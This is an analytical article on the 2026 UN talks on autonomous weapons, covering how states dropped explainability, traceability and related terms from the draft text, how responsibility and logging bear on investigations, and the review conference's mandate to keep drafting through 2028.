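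The United Kingdom objected to the word "traceable" because it thought some delegations took the word to mean tracing a weapon's actions back to a responsible person. It said that in technical use, traceability is the ability to reconstruct a system's history, its data and the logic behind its outputs, which is close to explainability. It therefore suggested referring only to explainability.

Utrecht University, speaking also for a law institute from the Asia-Pacific region, proposed a way to keep the clause's substance if the clause was not adopted. It pointed out that most of the ideas appeared elsewhere in the draft. The ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate required predictability, the rules on testing and biased data covered reliability, and the requirement that people understand a weapon's expected use and effects covered some of explainability. Traceability was covered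 least, so the university suggested adding a sentence asking states to keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them review what a weapon had done.

In den Bosch circulated a revised draft the next morning. According to the United Nations transcript, he said some states did not think these terms were agreed concepts in the law of war or had a shared meaning. He had tried to clarify them, but the revised draft no longer included "explainable." It kept "traceable," which was the opposite of what Britain had proposed.

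He also made a smaller change to the start of the paragraph. The July draft had asked states to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limits. The new draft asked them to ensure that these could be understood, because, he said, understanding itself is difficult to ensure. It is, but an army could now argue that issuing a clear manual was enough, whether or not its officers had read it. The change is like the difference between knowing something and being in a position to know it. An officer who ignored the manual would have no excuse, but the manual would not have protected the civilians she attacked.

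The United Nations transcript shows that in the afternoon Chile, Pakistan, Austria, Peru and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots regretted the loss of explainability. The United States wanted to go further and delete the whole clause. It was willing to work with the concepts but wanted the text to connect them clearly to compliance with the law of war, which it expected to take much more work. Israel also supported deletion and objected especially to "traceable", saying it was unclear what standard the word set or how it related to the law.

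Pakistan, Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru opposed deleting the clause, though several offered to adjust the wording. Peru said that if states reopened the clause, it would want "explainable" put back. The chair set the clause aside for further work, with little more than a day left.

On the last day he stopped the clock, a diplomatic practice that lets talks run late without officially missing a deadline. The report is therefore dated Friday 4 September, although states adopted it early on Saturday. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version removed all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also lost references to ethics and to design and development. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening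 widely supported provisions.

In den Bosch presented the result to another meeting the following week. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the risk-reduction measures rested on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood".

How much the final text lost by dropping "explainable" depends on what the word would have meant. On 3 September, Nottingham University had offered a definition that covered understanding a weapon's inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions, but not the reasons for an output. If states meant no more than that, the remaining requirement, "can be understood", would cover much of the same content. But if they meant that someone must be able to find out why a weapon chose a particular vehicle,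 "can be understood" does not replace what they gave up.

### Lawful attacks and human control

Several states defended the clause by arguing that nobody can lawfully use a weapon without foreseeing what it will do. Switzerland asked how an army could assess the likely harm to civilians if it could not predict a weapon's effects. Utrecht University added in its statement that the duties of precaution and proportionality presuppose predictability, although the law of war does not list it as a requirement.

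This argument gives strong support to predictability but little to explainability. Suppose one weapon produces a faithful account of every attack afterwards, but nobody can say beforehand whether it will hit two civilian vehicles or twenty. Another produces no accounts, but it hit a civilian vehicle ten times in 500 realistic trials. Only the second gives the commander a figure to weigh against the military advantage, though she would still have to ask whether the trials resembled the place where she plans to use it.

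Turkey feared that the clause would demand absolute predictability, which it argued is unrealistic for systems that learn and impossible to guarantee for any complex system or human operator. Pakistan replied that it was not asking for absolute predictability. Their positions seem close, since the word "adequately" would have met Turkey's main objection. But states would then have had to decide what was adequate, which probably depends on where the weapon is used. A weapon that picks the wrong target once in 50 attacks might be acceptable on the open sea but plainly unacceptable in a town.

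A second argument is that explainability helps people control weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (March 2026) holds that responsibility is possible only if people have meaningful control over weapons, and that a "functional understanding" of the weapon is a key part of such control. In September, the group added that explainability had always been one of the measures for achieving this understanding.

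Functional understanding means knowing what a system does and when it fails. Wood argues that soldiers can learn this from training and test results. Explanations are probably more useful to the engineers who correct the weapon and write the warnings than to soldiers.

So the argument from control supports giving explanations to developers and reliable warnings to commanders. The earlier draft instead called for effects to be explainable to "those responsible for their use", which would mainly mean commanders and operators.

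### Responsibility that cannot pass to a machine

The December 2025 draft stated that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible and accountable at all times for their decisions about these weapons, "since responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Few delegations disputed this. Mozambique concluded from this that more autonomy should not create a gap in responsibility.

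But even if a machine cannot be responsible, it does not follow that a person is. Sparrow accepts that a machine cannot be, and this is partly why he thinks nobody may be. If a weapon attacks a field hospital because of a fault that no reasonable test would have revealed, the commander is still responsible for deciding to launch it, which is all the draft strictly claimed. That does not by itself make her to blame for the attack on the hospital.

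The sentence makes better sense as a legal rule. States can agree that none of them may escape liability by blaming the software, as with strict liability for cars. The state that used the weapon would have to answer for the harm to the hospital even if its engineers never found the fault.

The group did not settle what "responsible" and "accountable" meant. When Russia proposed using both words in both halves of the sentence, the United States asked for time to think, saying that delegations disagreed about whether "accountable" meant the same as "responsible" or referred to holding people to account after they had broken a rule. On the second reading, accountability depends on what investigators can find out, so traceability matters a great deal.

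The draft also required states to ensure "individual accountability" for the use of these weapons, including by operating them within a responsible chain of command. One observer group, IHLYI, pointed out that the people held accountable might include those at private companies who design, program or maintain the weapons. Those people often know more about a weapon than its users do. An engineer who learned that a software update had made a weapon worse at recognising ambulances, and told nobody, might be much more to blame for an attack on an ambulance than the officer who launched the attack.

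### Finding out what went wrong

Pakistan said it could not see how states could ensure accountability without traceability. This seems to be the best argument for any of the four terms, at least on responsibility.

Consider Wood's anti-tank weapon, which can mistake a bulldozer for a tank. If it destroys a bulldozer and kills the driver, a good log could show several different things:

- The commander included a building site in the search area, although the manual warned against it.
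- She drew the area correctly, but a faulty navigation unit took the weapon outside it.
- Someone had installed new recognition software after the legal review, and nobody had tested it on bulldozers.

The blame would fall on different people in each case. Investigators could learn a lot from the log even if it didn't show why the software classified this bulldozer as a tank. If the army had also kept the sensor data and the exact version of the software, engineers could replay the attack and change one thing at a time, as an auditor can with a credit score.

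Without such records, even an honest army might be unable to tell these cases apart, and a dishonest one could blame the machine. Records may also influence people beforehand, because a commander who knows the log will show her search area has a reason to draw it carefully.

The British objection does not weaken this argument. Traceability overlaps with explainability if it includes reconstructing the logic behind an output, but it also covers the data, the software version and people's decisions, which an explanation of the output could omit. Dropping "traceable" and keeping "explainable" would have kept the requirement that is less useful to investigators. Israel's complaint that the standard was unclear is stronger, because an army could meet a bare demand for traceability with records of almost any quality. Utrecht University's sentence about operational logs was clearer because it specified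 what the records had to make possible.

The provision on investigations became shorter over the same period. The December version required states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that might have been unlawful, and for taking appropriate action. The draft of 3 September left out the words about investigating and reporting, and the United Kingdom remarked that the mechanisms no longer seemed to have a stated purpose.

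### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that the law of war already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It accepted that human control is important, but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take. It also argued that these weapons have large advantages and can reduce the harm that war does.

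The United States also opposes immediate treaty prohibitions and favours voluntary norms, according to the legal news service Jurist. Turkey joined the consensus in September only on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, Turkey added that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, and that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

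These states have a reasonable case on predictability. If a commander must already be able to foresee the effects of an attack, a clause that repeats this may add little, and it might cause trouble if lawyers read the new wording as a stricter duty. Supporters can answer that repetition does little harm, as Pakistan did about another paragraph that Russia considered redundant. A written requirement would also make it harder for a state to adopt a weapon before asking what it would do in a crowded street.

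The case is weaker on traceability. When the group discussed internal mechanisms for dealing with incidents, the United States asked it to replace "must" with "need to", because it wanted to reserve "must" for existing legal obligations and did not think this was one. If the United States is right, existing law does not require the arrangements that would let a state find out who was at fault. States may still have to investigate suspected war crimes, but they could find that nobody kept the data they need.

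The law of war does not generally require a reason for each machine output, so supporters of explainability cannot claim to be only restating it. They have to show that explanations would make attacks more careful or investigations more successful. Hardly any of the speakers in Geneva tried. Most said only that they regretted losing the term, or that it belonged with the others.

### Two more years of drafting

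The expert group recommended that the parties endorse its text at their review conference in November 2026 and decide how to continue. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported negotiating binding rules. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, more than half of its members. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

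The first proposals for the next stage were ambitious. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that seven countries called for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. A protocol adds to the convention and binds the states that accept it.

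The conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to either plan. Jurist reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented it from authorising treaty negotiations. Instead, the conference gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots considered the new mandate diluted.

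The choice between a protocol and a framework will not change what a commander knew when she launched a weapon, so it will have little direct effect on whether she is to blame for what the weapon did, but it could affect whether anyone can prove that she is. If a protocol required logs, a government that failed to keep them would be breaking the law, and the officials who decided not to keep them would also be at fault. Under a voluntary framework, those officials would only be ignoring advice, although they might be just as blameworthy if they did it to prevent an inquiry.

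States can still bring back any of the four terms, because the September report leaves later discussions free to reach a different result. On 3 September, Ireland had asked the group to keep the concepts in some form so that future diplomats could carry them forward. Those diplomats will now have to propose them again, and any agreed text will need the consent of the states that wanted the clause deleted.
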